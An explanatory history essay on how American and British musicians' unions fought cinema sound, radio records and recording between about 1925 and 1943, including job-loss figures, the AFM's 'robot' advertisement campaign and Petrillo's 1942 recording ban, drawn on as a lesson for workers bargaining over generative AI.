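# How organized musicians resisted recording and synthesizers, and what other professions can learn from it

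## How musicians earned a living, and what their unions could withhold

From the late 1920s onward, musicians' unions in the United States and Britain fought machines that could do part of their members' work. Recordings came first, in cinemas, on the radio and in jukeboxes, and synthesizers followed some forty years later. The unions bought newspaper advertisements, refused to make records, collected royalties to pay for live concerts, limited the hours of records that a broadcaster could play, and wrote minimum orchestra sizes into contracts. Some of these measures brought in jobs or money for years, while others failed. Screenwriters, actors, journalists and translators now bargain over generative AI, software that learns from existing works to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Like the musicians, they must work out what a profession can gain by resisting a machine that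 does its work. The answer depends largely on what the jobs were and how far the union controlled who could take them.

### The work in about 1925

The best steady jobs in American music in 1925 were in theatre pits. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) attributes most theatre employment before film to about 200 orchestras, averaging eight players each. Silent film multiplied theatre employment roughly tenfold because exhibitors wanted music under the pictures, and by 1926 some 22,000 musicians played in pits across the country. A cinema player earned around $60 a week, and symphony managers struggled to hire good ones away.

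Cinemas varied enormously in how many musicians they employed. A 1922 poll of theatre owners found that solo piano was by far the most common accompaniment, according to *Strike Up the Orchestra* (Kramer, 2019), yet 300 American theatres already had orchestras of thirty or more by 1920. A medium-sized neighbourhood cinema had five to ten players, according to the film historian Scott Eyman, quoted in ArtsJournal's *How Live Music Shaped Silent Movies*. The 300 large orchestras provided at least 9,000 jobs, roughly two in five of the 22,000 cinema jobs, though the figures come from different years. A few hundred managers could therefore upend a large part of the profession.

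A clarinettist's memoir, MusicWeb International's *Keep Music Live*, estimates that Britain had more than 3,500 halls showing films by 1914. Small halls usually had fewer than four players, often just a pianist, while the largest city cinemas had thirty to sixty. By 1927, the memoir estimates, most British musicians worked in cinemas. Many of these cinema musicians were women. *Women Musicians in British Silent Cinema Prior to 1930* describes how piano and violin teachers filled posts in new cinemas around 1910, and how more women joined during the First World War, facing some hostility from within the trade.

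Other work was spread across many kinds of venue. Trios and quintets played between the acts of plays. Music hall orchestras rehearsed ten or twelve new acts on a Monday morning and played for them that week. Seaside towns hired summer bands, a few with 40 or 50 players, and hotels, restaurants and cafés kept small groups. A dance might need one fiddler or a dozen players, depending on who was paying. In the United States, dance bands had toured since about 1910, but Prohibition, which began in 1920, had closed many of the places that sold liquor and hired musicians.

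An American player might therefore work for several employers in a short time, often without dealing with them directly. A contractor who knew the local talent picked the band, and contractors who competed on price pushed wages down. Many union members also had another trade and played for extra money, so membership figures overstate how many people lived by music.

American musicians at first played on radio for nothing, for the publicity, until union branches set wage scales. In Chicago, James Caesar Petrillo, who became head of the city's branch in 1922 and of the national union in 1940, made the stations pay. Izod's *Screen Tests* draws on the British union's journals of 1925 and 1926 to show that the union saw radio as both an opportunity and a threat. As long as the BBC relayed live performances, the union expected broadcasting to create work, and it concentrated on winning an extra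 fee for players whose concerts were broadcast.

Izod finds little concern about the gramophone among British union members in the mid-1920s. Leiter thinks that before the 1930s records created more demand for live music than they displaced, though he gives no figures.

### Two unions built from local branches

Delegates from local musicians' unions founded the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) in 1896, as part of the American Federation of Labor, the main confederation of American unions. An older national league had spent years arguing over whether musicians were artists or workers, and the AFM treated them as workers. Its city branches, called locals, enrolled players, set prices and dealt with most employers. Membership reached a pre-Depression peak of 146,326 in 1929. Theatre musicians made up nearly a fifth of members in the 1920s and supplied much of the union's strength.

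The national office could overrule the locals. From 1919 the president could set aside almost any union rule by executive order, except on finances. Local contracts came to include a clause that made them subject to the national union's present and future rules, which let the national office call a local out on strike even mid-contract. In 1921 the New York local refused to accept members arriving from other cities, and the AFM suspended it. The local struck the theatres and lost, and the theatre owners narrowly decided to deal with the national union. A replacement local with a two-dollar entrance fee soon had 12,000 members.

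The British union began on 7 May 1893, when a 21-year-old theatre clarinettist, Joseph Williams, gathered about twenty players in Manchester. *120 years ago today* (Williamson, 2013) reproduces its first rules, which set a minimum fee of 17 shillings for a ball in town and a guinea for one farther out, required pay for extra rehearsals, and forbade members to send a non-member to any engagement. Williams admitted amateurs at half the yearly subscription because he thought they would do less damage inside the union than outside it. By the end of the year the union had 1,093 members.

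It soon became the Amalgamated Musicians' Union, which merged with the London players' organization in 1921 to form the Musicians' Union (MU). The MU had around 20,000 members in the late 1920s, according to Scottish Left Review's *Music lessons for the movement?*. In the early years each branch set its own prices, and branches accused one another of undercutting. Newcastle listed prices for fourteen types of engagement, from grand opera to garden parties.

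### The closed shop

In a closed shop, people can get and keep a particular job only if they belong to a particular union. Williamson and Cloonan (2016) take this definition from the labour scholar McCarthy in *Players' work time*.

Musicians needed such an arrangement more than most skilled workers did because one player could easily sit in for another. British theatre musicians regularly sent deputies, who read the part at sight with no rehearsal. The clarinettist's memoir describes this as terrifying for the deputy, but the performance went ahead. A strike could close a pit only if those who could deputize also belonged to the union and refused to play.

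The AFM came close to achieving that. By 1905, in Leiter's judgement, it controlled its trade more completely than any other union in the American Federation of Labor. It published an "unfair list" of employers who had broken its rules or refused to deal with it, and barred members from working for them. Expulsion could end a career, and any member who sought a court injunction was expelled automatically. A transfer rule let members of one local work in another's territory, which gave travelling players a reason to join instead of competing from outside. When the New York local bargained with theatres and hotels, the national union kept away potential strikebreakers from other cities. The local did not negotiate with many smaller employers, who had to pay the price it announced or do without music.

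The MU had much less of this power. It enforced closed shops in some towns and later, in practice, in broadcasting, theatres and orchestras, but Williamson and Cloonan note that Britain has never had an all-out strike of musicians. In an episode Izod recounts, the MU won a legal ruling in the mid-1920s that cinema managers could not force musicians to work seven days a week. After the General Strike of 1926, many managers ignored such rulings, rightly confident that enough players would break ranks.

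The AFM protected pay rates and the number of positions for musicians, but it did not protect any individual's job. Employers could hire and fire on merit. The union also could not limit the number of musicians, because players learned their instruments outside it and anyone it shut out would work for less, so it admitted applicants on easy terms.

A theatre's takings hardly depend on whether twelve or fifteen musicians are in the pit, so a manager who must pay each player more can hire fewer. Leiter reports that employers did this when wages rose in the 1910s. Union locals responded with staffing minimums, contract rules that required a given job or theatre to employ at least a set number of musicians. A staffing minimum can look to an employer like paying people to do nothing, but the union used it to stop employers from offsetting higher wages by dismissing players.

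Williamson and Cloonan follow the labour scholar Batstone in tracing workers' power to their ability to disrupt production, the scarcity of their labour and their political influence. The closed shop created scarcity in a crowded trade. Politics also helped. In 1908 Congress barred army and navy bands from competing with civilian musicians, though the Navy complied inconsistently until 1934, and the MU pressed the Ministry of Labour to keep foreign bands out. These rules were aimed at competing musicians, and they affected machines only where the union could influence the people who built them, ran them or played the music on them.

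Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* records that from 1912 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) authorized locals to demand that a union member operate any mechanical instrument that replaced all or part of an orchestra. The AFM backed this demand with a boycott of the instrument maker Wurlitzer and with support from the stagehands' union, which included the projectionists. Their support was valuable because projectionists, unlike pianists, could stop the film. In 1916 the AFM added that a machine must not reduce the minimum number of players.

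### What a recording, a synthesizer and generative AI each replace

The bandleader John Philip Sousa warned against "mechanical music" in 1906, and in the 1910s manufacturers were openly selling it to cinemas as a saving on wages. Musicology Now's *Mechanical Instruments and Taylorized Musical Labor* describes a theatre organ, advertised in 1917, that supposedly needed no operator, and a 1913 attachment that let one pianist add bells, xylophone, drums and storm effects with the right hand. The organ was meant to replace every player, while the attachment kept the pianist and replaced the other musicians. Later machines differ in similar ways, and those differences determine who loses work and what a union can do about it.

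A recording repeats a performance. Musicians play once, and the result can fill any number of cinemas, bars or radio programmes. The people it threatens are live players, who would otherwise have performed in those places. It also creates a smaller group of recording musicians, who earn mainly from studio sessions and whose interests can run against those of everyone else in the union. But each new recording needs musicians to make it. Petrillo was arguing by 1929 that this set his members apart from other workers whom machines displaced, because the musician was helping to make the thing that replaced him. The argument is partly a complaint, but it also identifies a source of leverage: musicians can refuse to record. (They cannot recall the records already in the shops.)

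A synthesizer generates sound electronically and lets one person imitate strings, brass or drums in a new performance, following the conductor or singer as those players would have. It threatens musicians in studios, theatre pits and dance bands, chiefly those who play in sections. Williamson and Cloonan class synthesizers and drum machines under "de-skilling", and keep "replacement" for cases like sound film. That first label fits the musician at the keyboard better than the violinists who were not hired, but it does explain why unions found synthesizers awkward. The person operating one is a musician, probably a union member, and an employer needs only one who is willing. The boundary of the profession also changes. In the 1990s the MU began admitting DJs, whom it might once have regarded as competitors. Samplers, which build new parts out of recorded notes, are somewhere between a recording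 and a synthesizer.

Generative AI trained on old recordings can produce new, finished tracks without a recording session. This directly threatens recording musicians, along with composers and producers who supply music for advertisements, games and background listening. Concert players are less exposed, at least where the audience has come to watch people play. Recording musicians gained from the phonograph, but they are now among the first to lose out. Refusing to play is also less effective than it was in Petrillo's day, because the training material already exists and record companies own much of it. Performers' leverage now has to come largely from copyright, from contracts that require their consent, or from work that buyers still want humans to do.

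### Five questions to ask of each dispute

Unions announced victories that evaporated, and employers predicted ruin that never came. Five questions help to get past both:

1. What did the union demand?
2. What could it withhold?
3. What substitutes did the employer have?
4. Who received the gain?
5. How long did it last?

Unions variously sought to keep a machine out, keep players employed beside it, or take a share of the money it earned. Williamson and Cloonan think the MU has been "at least as opportunist as it has been oppositional", which usefully corrects the picture of musicians as machine-breakers. A union needs the machine to succeed if it wants a share of the earnings, but may need it to fail, or at least stay expensive, if it wants jobs.

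Even a solid strike achieves little if the employer can carry on comfortably without the strikers, and employers planned for this. A case in Harvard Business Reports (1930) concerns a San Francisco theatre with about 3,000 seats that showed sound films and several vaudeville acts. Its musicians had not threatened to strike, but the chain's executives wanted to be ready in case they did. The films had recorded sound and could run without a pit orchestra, but the vaudeville acts were harder to put on without one.

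The fourth question often has an awkward answer. A payment for a record can go to the players who made it, to the players it put out of work, or to the union itself, and these may be different people who disagree about whether the record should exist. The union's many part-time members will also welcome a scheme that spreads a little work widely, even though it does little for someone trying to make a living from music.

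How long a gain lasted often depended on things no contract covered, such as a new law, a cheaper machine or a change in what audiences liked. The MU's own journal conceded this in July 1925, in a passage that Izod quotes: "No organisation can stand against the public tastes, caprice, and fashion". By 1932 sound film had taken over Britain's cinemas and eliminated the largest source of work the country's musicians had ever had.

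## Sound film and the campaign against canned music, 1927 to 1934

### Why the orchestras went so quickly

In August 1927, American cinemas had 140 sound projectors in use. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas could show sound films, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review (August 1931). Musicians lost more work to recorded scores than to recorded speech. Studios supplied the music on the film or on a synchronized disc, so a manager who rented a film already had its accompaniment.

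A big theatre could save a lot of money by replacing its orchestra with sound equipment. The equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a fifteen-piece orchestra cost close to $50,000 a year, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York local's magazine, *Allegro*, that condenses a chapter by the historian Robin Kelley. The orchestra therefore cost about $960 a week, so a manager who dismissed all of its players recovered the price of the equipment in nine to sixteen weeks.

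Smaller cinemas had less to save, and they also had to pay more for projection. Under most union agreements, two licensed operators now ran a sound projector, whereas one operator and a boy had run a silent one. A Bureau survey of Washington, D.C., in the November 1931 Monthly Labor Review is detailed enough to roughly estimate both effects. The Washington rows below assume that each dismissed musician earned $75 a week, the bottom of the usual range there.

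| Theatre | Musicians' pay saved per week | Extra projection pay per week | Weeks to recover $9,000 to $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-piece orchestra (Allegro's figures) | $960 | not included | 9 to 16 |
| Five large downtown cinemas, Washington (average) | $750 | $100 | 14 to 23 |
| Eleven better neighbourhood cinemas, Washington (average) | $95 | $62 | about 270 to 450 |

The last row leaves out seven relief players, so the true saving was somewhat larger. Even so, the owner of a neighbourhood cinema can hardly have bought the equipment to save one organist's wages. Audiences wanted talking pictures, and once the equipment was installed, the organist had nothing to do. Some of Washington's smaller cinemas could not afford to convert and closed. A pay cut might have kept some downtown players in work a little longer, but it would have done very little for the neighbourhood organist.

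### How many Americans lost theatre work

Estimates of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 lost jobs all circulate. The best evidence comes from a tax. In 1928 the AFM began to collect 2 percent of players' earnings for a defence fund, and its treasurer kept count of the theatre musicians who paid. There were 19,780 in the fiscal year 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after. The last figure is 9,985 below the first, so about half of these musicians had lost their places in two years. (The Bureau printed the difference as 9,885.)

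The *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930), published in the union's journal, International Musician, starts from a slightly lower figure, 19,250. That makes the first year's loss 5,390, though the report prints 5,490, apparently a subtraction error. *A Robot Has No Soul*, Black Gate's history of the union's advertisements, puts the number of members thrown out of work at 5,000, which is close to this first-year loss.

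The 10,000 figure has two origins. Joseph Weber, the AFM's president, gave it to TIME in October 1929 as his estimate of how many musicians were jobless. His treasurer later counted little more than half that many theatre jobs lost that year. The Bureau's two-year figure was then close to 10,000 as well.

Roughly 20,000 players had theatre jobs before the losses began. That figure can be the number of jobs lost only if all of those players lost their jobs, but almost half were still paying the levy in mid-1931. If the estimate of 22,000 cinema players in 1926 is right, the loss by 1931 was closer to 12,000. Black Gate's statement that more than 80 percent were out of work by the end of that year is hard to reconcile with the levy, unless the second half of 1931 was catastrophic.

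In Washington the Bureau tried to find out what had happened to 101 musicians who had lost cinema jobs. Eleven had found full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels, and 19 had part-time work such as broadcasting or teaching. Another 21 had taken up other occupations, 20 had left the city, and 22 had not worked since, including nine who had nobody to support them. The Bureau could not trace the other eight. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of the change to sound, reprints the Bureau's notes on one pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small theatre. By 1931 he had sat a civil service examination as a translator, and his family was living on his wife's earnings from occasional sewing.

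Radio helped musicians a little. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But in one four-week period in 1931, 81 players shared $5,086, or about $63 each, which was less than most of the city's theatre musicians earned in a week. Weber thought that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from broadcasting.

### Separating sound from the Depression

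Cinemas began dismissing musicians while business was booming. Allegro reports that weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, and in July 1929 the general manager of the Fox studio said that cinemas were doing 30 percent more business than the year before. Almost a year before the stock market crash, Variety (1928), the entertainment trade paper, reported that the Loew's chain had dismissed about 125 musicians in the New York area and at least 100 elsewhere.

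The Bureau chose Washington to isolate the effect of sound. It believed the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size, and every cinema there had converted to sound. Of Washington's 193 permanent cinema musicians, 121 lost their jobs, or 63 percent. The national loss was about 50 percent, when only 60 percent of cinemas had sound. Washington is an imperfect control, since the Depression also affected it and the dismissals came a year after the crash, but it is still good evidence that sound alone could cause losses on this scale.

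The Depression then eliminated playing jobs that had survived the arrival of sound film. Theatres that combined films with vaudeville still needed an orchestra of seven to about forty players for the live acts. When attendance finally fell, owners cut the vaudeville first because they believed the films drew the crowds, and the musicians and stagehands lost their jobs. The slump also made other work harder to find. Of the 443 members of the Washington local who lived mainly by music, only 210 had permanent or temporary playing jobs when the Bureau made its survey.

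Few musicians could return to the older theatres, which had already been in decline for years. The number of theatres in the country that could host a touring play fell from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927. Silent film had taken much of their audience, and for a decade musicians had benefited from the change.

### Strikes and contracts

Local unions fought first, by striking. In 1927 musicians in St. Louis struck twice and won seven weeks at full pay without having to play, since the films already had sound. The settlement was in effect severance pay, and decent by the standards of 1927. Other locals made similar deals, and in some theatres the orchestra played for ninety seconds between shows. In 1928 locals in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and elsewhere tried to copy St. Louis, but they could not stop the dismissals.

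Washington's musicians did better. The first cinema there installed sound in December 1927 and the last had converted by mid-1930, but the orchestras stayed until the union local signed a new agreement with the theatre owners in October 1930. Earlier contracts presumably protected them. Musicians in theatres that converted early therefore kept their jobs for a year or more after sound was installed.

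Under the new agreement, the three largest houses, which still had stage shows, kept 61 of their 78 musicians in the winter season and 55 in summer. The five big downtown cinemas that showed only films went from 58 musicians to eight organists. Outside the big downtown houses, belonging to the union made almost no difference. The smaller white cinemas kept one permanent player out of 34, and the city's cinemas for Black audiences, where the musicians had no union, kept two out of 23.

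Projectionists could still have stopped the screenings, and their union had an agreement to cooperate with the musicians in strikes. But its members were now doing very well. Assistants in Washington who had earned about $15 a week became full projectionists at $40 to $85. The projectionists' and stagehands' union grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president credited sound film with the whole increase. Theatre chains claimed that they had hired more projectionists than they had dismissed musicians. The figures for Washington do not support that claim, since the total number of projectionists and assistants there rose only from 103 to 107. The two unions also had no arrangement to let displaced musicians train as projectionists.

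The musicians also failed in court. In May 1929 the San Francisco local sued to stop theatres from using sound equipment unless they also employed organists or orchestras.

Local 802 in New York wanted more aggressive action than the national leadership. Weber met its members in March 1929 but failed to persuade them. A committee of ten then proposed a 25 percent increase in the price of recorded music and a royalty on talking pictures, with the proceeds going to a relief fund for musicians. The AFM won record royalties for a similar fund in 1943 and 1944. The local also tried to ration work among its own members. It raised its entrance fee to $100 and admitted no more than 20 people a month, but a plan to share jobs divided the members.

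Local 802 resumed its campaign in 1936, picketing cinemas and printing 50,000 buttons. By then it stressed that it did not object to recorded music itself, but wanted owners to rehire the people they had dismissed to increase profits. The campaign had no concrete success. The AFM's 1937 convention opposed the local's proposals, which included a ban on recording, and the local called off its strike that July.

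### Why the AFM did not refuse to record

The studios still needed musicians to record their scores, so the AFM's members could in theory have withheld their labor. Weber admitted that he had believed in this strategy for a time. In *President Weber's Annual Report* (Weber, 1931), presented to that year's convention, he explained why he had given it up. He expected ridicule if the AFM refused to record, because it would be telling the public that it could hear only what the AFM approved. He thought that strikes, pickets and boycotts would merely advertise the films. In his experience, people might pity workers who had lost their jobs to a machine, but they did not stop buying what the machine made.

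The year before, Weber had argued more generally that weavers had smashed machines and cigar makers had opposed them, and neither had gained anything. He added that a union that lost a strike was weakened and needed years to recover before it could do anything useful for its members. But he insisted that he would strike whenever there was a fighting chance.

His argument is strongest for the theatres, where walkouts by the St. Louis and Chicago players had already achieved little. It is much weaker for the recording studios, where nobody had tried one. A few hundred players supplied the music for the whole country, so only they would have had to refuse, but they would have given up the best wages of their lives for the benefit of others. The AFM came to a different judgement in 1942, when it stopped its members from recording.

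### The robot advertisements

With only persuasion left, Weber first tried to buy radio time, but he found the broadcasters unsympathetic and tied to the film companies, so he turned to newspapers. The defence fund could cover the expense. Theatre players together earned about $1 million a week, so their 2 percent contributions brought in roughly $20,000 a week.

The first advertisement appeared on 21 October 1929 in about 600 American and Canadian newspapers. It showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The AFM budgeted $500,000, and by the end of 1931 it had spent an estimated $1.1 million on about 40 advertisements. In later ones the robot fed instruments into a meat grinder, pestered an unwilling muse, and nursed a baby who represented future audiences.

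The union was careful about its target. A spokesman accepted that sound had made dialogue possible and objected only to theatres that used the new interest in talking pictures as an excuse to replace live music. From there the advertisements made several arguments:

- **Art.** A machine could spare people dull labour but could not do the work of a gifted musician, because it had no soul.
- **Value.** Theatre owners were cutting costs for their own profit, and the customer was getting less.
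- **Training.** *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, in Smithsonian magazine, reproduces an advertisement of June 1930 which complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres. Such a small pool, the union argued, could not sustain the art.

The argument about training holds even for a listener who likes the recording. If theatre work disappears, fewer people will have reason to spend years learning an instrument, and eventually the studios will have fewer good players to choose from. Walter Damrosch, a famous conductor who worked for the National Broadcasting Company, disagreed. He compared the campaign to the hand weavers' resistance and said that recorded sound would spread a taste for fine music and so create new orchestras. Weber replied that if canned music was as good as Damrosch said, it would satisfy the new demand by itself. He also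 pointed out that symphony orchestras had always depended on rich donors, whereas theatres had paid their musicians out of ticket sales.

### The Music Defense League

Early in 1930 the AFM started printing membership coupons for a new organization, the Music Defense League. Readers who signed one declared that they opposed eliminating live music from theatres. The coupons ran in 900 newspapers and fifteen magazines, and the union issued 3,000 ballot boxes for the counters of music shops. In *Amazing Demand for Real Music*, Weber (1930) told members that staff were filing the coupons by city and throwing out duplicates so that the union could confront local theatre owners with the names of their customers.

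An advertisement that March announced 1,785,229 members in sixty days. The union made the count itself, but the figure is not absurd for a coupon that ran in 900 newspapers. By the June convention the total had passed two million, according to International Musician (1930), and the delegates voted unanimously to continue the campaign. In 1932 Weber claimed three million. Sign-ups had therefore slowed drastically after the first two months, when nearly 30,000 people joined each day.

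The early total was about a ninth of the 16 million people who Weber believed went to the cinema each week in the United States and Canada, and a fiftieth of Allegro's figure of 90 million weekly attendances.

### Why sympathy did not turn into ticket-buying

Members of the League made no promises, and sending in a coupon cost them a stamp at most. The AFM had ruled out a boycott, and it never asked its supporters to avoid sound films or to favour cinemas that kept their orchestras. Theatre owners therefore probably saw no difference between customers who had signed and those who had not.

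The union's distinction between good dialogue and bad music was reasonable in principle, but audiences could not act on it because both came with the same picture. Even a determined supporter had to accept the canned score in order to hear the actors, and few people would give up talking pictures for the sake of the band.

Many moviegoers had no great band to miss. Newspapers that discussed the campaign made this point with some relish, though some were presumably also being paid to print it. The *Capital Times* of Madison, Wisconsin, thought recorded music as acceptable as that of most local orchestras. The *Montana Standard* added that it was cheaper and reached isolated towns. People who had been listening to a tired pianist could now hear a Hollywood orchestra, with the same performance at every showing.

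Weber thought the advertising had worked. He told the 1931 convention that production of canned music for theatres had fallen, in some cases by 75 percent, and that the studios were making far fewer musical films because the union had turned the public against them. But he also said that the novelty of talking pictures had worn off, which could explain the decline without the advertising. Films with fewer songs still did not need an orchestra in the pit. He predicted, wrongly, that theatres would soon be hiring musicians again.

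His better argument was that without the campaign, employers would have tried to cut the pay of the musicians who still had theatre jobs. The union's figures show that average weekly pay in theatres fell only from about $50 in 1928–29 to $49 in 1929–30, while more than a quarter of the jobs disappeared. That is remarkable for a trade with so many people out of work, but it does not prove much about the effect of the advertising. Contracts still protected many players, and the small cinemas that dismissed their musicians had tended to pay less, so the average could have held up even if some of the remaining musicians took a cut.

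### The Hollywood players

The musicians in that advertisement about Hollywood belonged to the union. A 1929 newspaper, quoted in *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* by Pessimists Archive, reported that they were earning "concert artists' wages" for the first time by recording the music their colleagues were protesting against. *Canned Music* (1930), a report from New York in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, put their pay at £2 an hour and described them as lukewarm about the campaign.

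The AFM limited its Hollywood members to nine hours of studio work a week. At £2 an hour, they could earn up to £18, or about $87 at the exchange rate of the time. A theatre musician in Washington worked 42 hours for $75 to $90. Even under the cap, a studio player could earn a good theatre wage in less than a quarter of the time.

Pessimists Archive suggests that the union imposed the cap because it feared that rich members would lose interest in collective bargaining. The union may simply have wanted to spread the best-paid work among more people, as New York members had proposed for their own city. Either way, the cap reduced the earnings of the players whom recording had helped. Those players had nothing to gain directly from the campaign, and its complete success would have eliminated their jobs.

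This was the first serious division between studio and theatre musicians. The studio players were a few hundred people in a union of about 140,000, so the AFM could oppose recording with little dissent from its own members.

### Britain

Britain had about 16,000 cinema musicians in 1928. Conversion to sound started later than in the United States and went faster. Izod gives the Glasgow branch's figures for Scotland. In September 1929, 14 cinemas had sound and 70 musicians were unemployed. A year later, only 27 cinemas had yet to convert, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. By January 1931, no more than two dozen still had cinema jobs, all in rural Scotland and the Borders.

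In June 1931, 4,478 people in Great Britain were registered as wholly unemployed and looking for work as musicians. The Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, gave Parliament this figure but had no information on how many of them had lost their jobs to talking films (Hansard, 1931). The figure covers every kind of musician and leaves out anyone who had taken other work, was getting by on teaching a few pupils or had not registered, so it does not measure how many cinema jobs were lost.

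The MU's membership fell by almost two thirds, from 19,753 in 1924 to 6,772 in 1934. The fall from its peak was probably steeper, since the union claimed in January 1928 to have the largest membership in its history. Sound film hurt the MU more than the AFM because cinemas had employed most of Britain's working musicians. Fewer than one in six AFM members had theatre jobs, and more than half did not make their living from music and kept paying dues regardless of what happened to theatre work.

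The AFM could spend a million dollars on advertisements featuring robots, but the MU was struggling to pay its staff and dismissed some of its organizers as subscription income fell sharply. Managers used the growing number of unemployed players to push down wages for those still working.

The Variety Artists' Federation, which represented stage performers, urged the British public to stay away from any theatre that had dismissed its musicians, artists and stage staff and switched entirely to talking pictures. Weber would not ask Americans to do the same. The British cinemas converted despite the federation's appeal.

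Unemployed players who turned to teaching found few pupils, as there was little point in training for a profession that had just lost most of its jobs. Ethel Snowden, wife of the Labour Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked in a speech whether many of the players might be better employed as "butchers, bakers, or candle-stick-makers". The union deeply resented the remark, but many cinema musicians did have to find another trade.

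## The American recording ban of 1942 to 1944

### From advertisements to refusals

While Weber appealed to the public, Petrillo put pressure on Chicago's radio stations. In 1928 his local got them to let only union members play records on the air, so a musician had work whenever a station broadcast a record. In 1931 he called a strike of the city's radio musicians for midnight on New Year's Eve, partly to keep records out of commercial programmes, then settled for shorter working hours. In 1935, according to Wald, the stations agreed to destroy every record after playing it once. A new copy cost only about 75 cents, so the agreement is unlikely to have persuaded any station to hire a band.

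From 1 February 1937 Petrillo went further and forbade Chicago members to make records or transcriptions (discs made only for radio stations) without permission from the local's board. He knew that the work might move to other cities, but Leiter quotes him as saying, "Someone had to start the move." Several record companies did leave Chicago. TIME's *A.F.M.'s Ultimatum* estimated the players' losses at $125,000, Wald at $150,000 and Leiter at $250,000. The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods. TIME was writing in 1937, while Wald counts one year and Leiter eighteen months.

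Weber then took up the threat himself, after the AFM's 1937 convention opposed a ban but told him to fight mechanical music. He summoned the radio and record companies and threatened a national radio strike and an end to all recording. The threat alone did more for radio musicians than the robot advertisements had done for theatre musicians. After fourteen weeks of talks, the networks and their affiliated stations, which had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, agreed to spend another $2 million. By May 1938, 131 affiliates that had never had a staff orchestra employed one.

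The federal government soon undid this gain. In November 1939 the Justice Department announced that agreements forcing employers to hire unnecessary workers violated antitrust law. The stations let the deal lapse in 1940, and the number of staff musicians fell even as the number of stations grew.

### Who controlled a record after its sale

Musicians had also tried to control their records through property law. American songwriters could collect fees when stations broadcast their songs, and film producers had held copyright in their pictures since 1912. Neither performers nor American record companies had a comparable right in a record, although British record companies did. The AFM therefore wanted record labels to carry the words "for home use only", and it encouraged lawsuits to test whether stations had to obey them.

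The bandleader Fred Waring won the first important case, *Waring v. WDAS*. When he recorded for Victor in 1932, he insisted that the labels forbid radio use. WDAS, a Philadelphia station, broadcast the records anyway in 1935. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled for Waring in 1937 on two grounds. It held that his interpretation of a song was a novel artistic creation, which he could own separately from the composer's tune. It also found that he and the station were competing for the same advertisers, and that he would struggle to keep charging $13,500 a week for live performances if a station could buy his record for 75 cents.

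A lower federal court had barred a station from broadcasting the restricted records of Paul Whiteman, another bandleader, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision in *RCA v. Whiteman*. (Leiter dates the ruling to 1940, Wald to 1939.) The appeals court held that a bandleader's property right in a performance ended with the sale of the record. RCA, which made the records and was a party to the case, also lost. Waring's victory applied only in Pennsylvania, and North Carolina had already abolished any such right by statute. South Carolina and Florida soon did the same.

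Performers could now set conditions on a record only before making it. The AFM had begun to license record companies in 1938, and Broadcasting's *AFM Winding Up Radio-Music Accord* (1938) reports that it gave the first licence form to the three largest that June. The union tried to use these licences to restrict records to home use. After Whiteman lost in court, the union's own lawyer considered that clause useless, but the union could still refuse to supply musicians.

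### The order of 1 August 1942

As national president, Petrillo first made sure the recording companies would have nobody else to hire. He took the solo instrumentalists away from a rival union and finally brought the Boston Symphony into the AFM. On 25 June 1942, with the backing of two conventions, he notified the companies that members would stop making records and transcriptions on 1 August.

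Petrillo had made no demands, and in January 1943 a Senate subcommittee spent three days trying to find out what he wanted. The National Association of Broadcasters' *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a bulletin from the radio stations' trade body, reprints the exchanges. "We want more work," Petrillo said. When the senators asked who was supposed to provide it, he named the record companies, then 201 radio stations that employed no musicians, and then said that a direct answer was nearly impossible.

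Petrillo had a legal reason to be vague about his demands. Thurman Arnold, who ran antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, would have treated a written demand on the stations as an illegal boycott, and his department had already ended the 1937 agreement. The department sued over the ban anyway. A federal judge found that the ban was a labor dispute, so the law did not allow him to issue an injunction, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision in February 1943.

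Petrillo also had the practical problem of striking against the wrong employers. The record companies already hired all the players they needed. The stations and bars that used records instead of musicians often employed none, so his members had no labour to withhold from them. He told the senators that he was "using Whiteman as a club" to get work for other people.

The ban was poorly targeted. Leiter estimates that 80 percent of records went to homes, 19 percent to jukeboxes and only 1 percent to radio stations, and the AFM had no objection to home listening. But a station needed only one copy, and players in a studio could not know where each copy would go. A 1942 government survey found that programmes with music filled 76 percent of airtime, and that more than half of them used recordings. At stations outside the networks, over 80 percent of them did.

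Petrillo made some exceptions. Members could record for the armed forces, and he promised to lift the ban if President Roosevelt asked. For the first month he also allowed transcriptions that stations would play once and then destroy, but his lawyers warned that favouring one kind of disc might be illegal.

### How the companies carried on

The companies had five weeks' notice and used it to record as much as they could. They had at first thought Petrillo was bluffing and expected the government to forbid a wartime strike, according to *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), a lawyer's account in the New York local's magazine. They released the stockpiled recordings gradually and searched their catalogues for old ones to reissue. Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All" became a hit as a reissue, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*.

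A shortage of shellac, which made up about a fifth of a record, also made it easier for the record companies to hold out. The government had cut the industry's supply by 70 percent in April 1942, so the companies could not have pressed many more records even with musicians available. Even so, the supply of new music ran down. In the week of 21 April 1943, Billboard's jukebox section listed no new records.

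Singers were the most promising substitute because they did not belong to the AFM. The companies recorded them with choirs that imitated the missing instruments. In June 1943 Petrillo barred the union's arrangers from working on these records and asked leading singers to stop making them. Singers still needed AFM players behind them on the radio and on stage, so they had reason to comply. "Whatever Mr. Petrillo says, well, that's it," said Perry Como. Sinatra had reportedly agreed too, but he began a series of choir-backed records that month.

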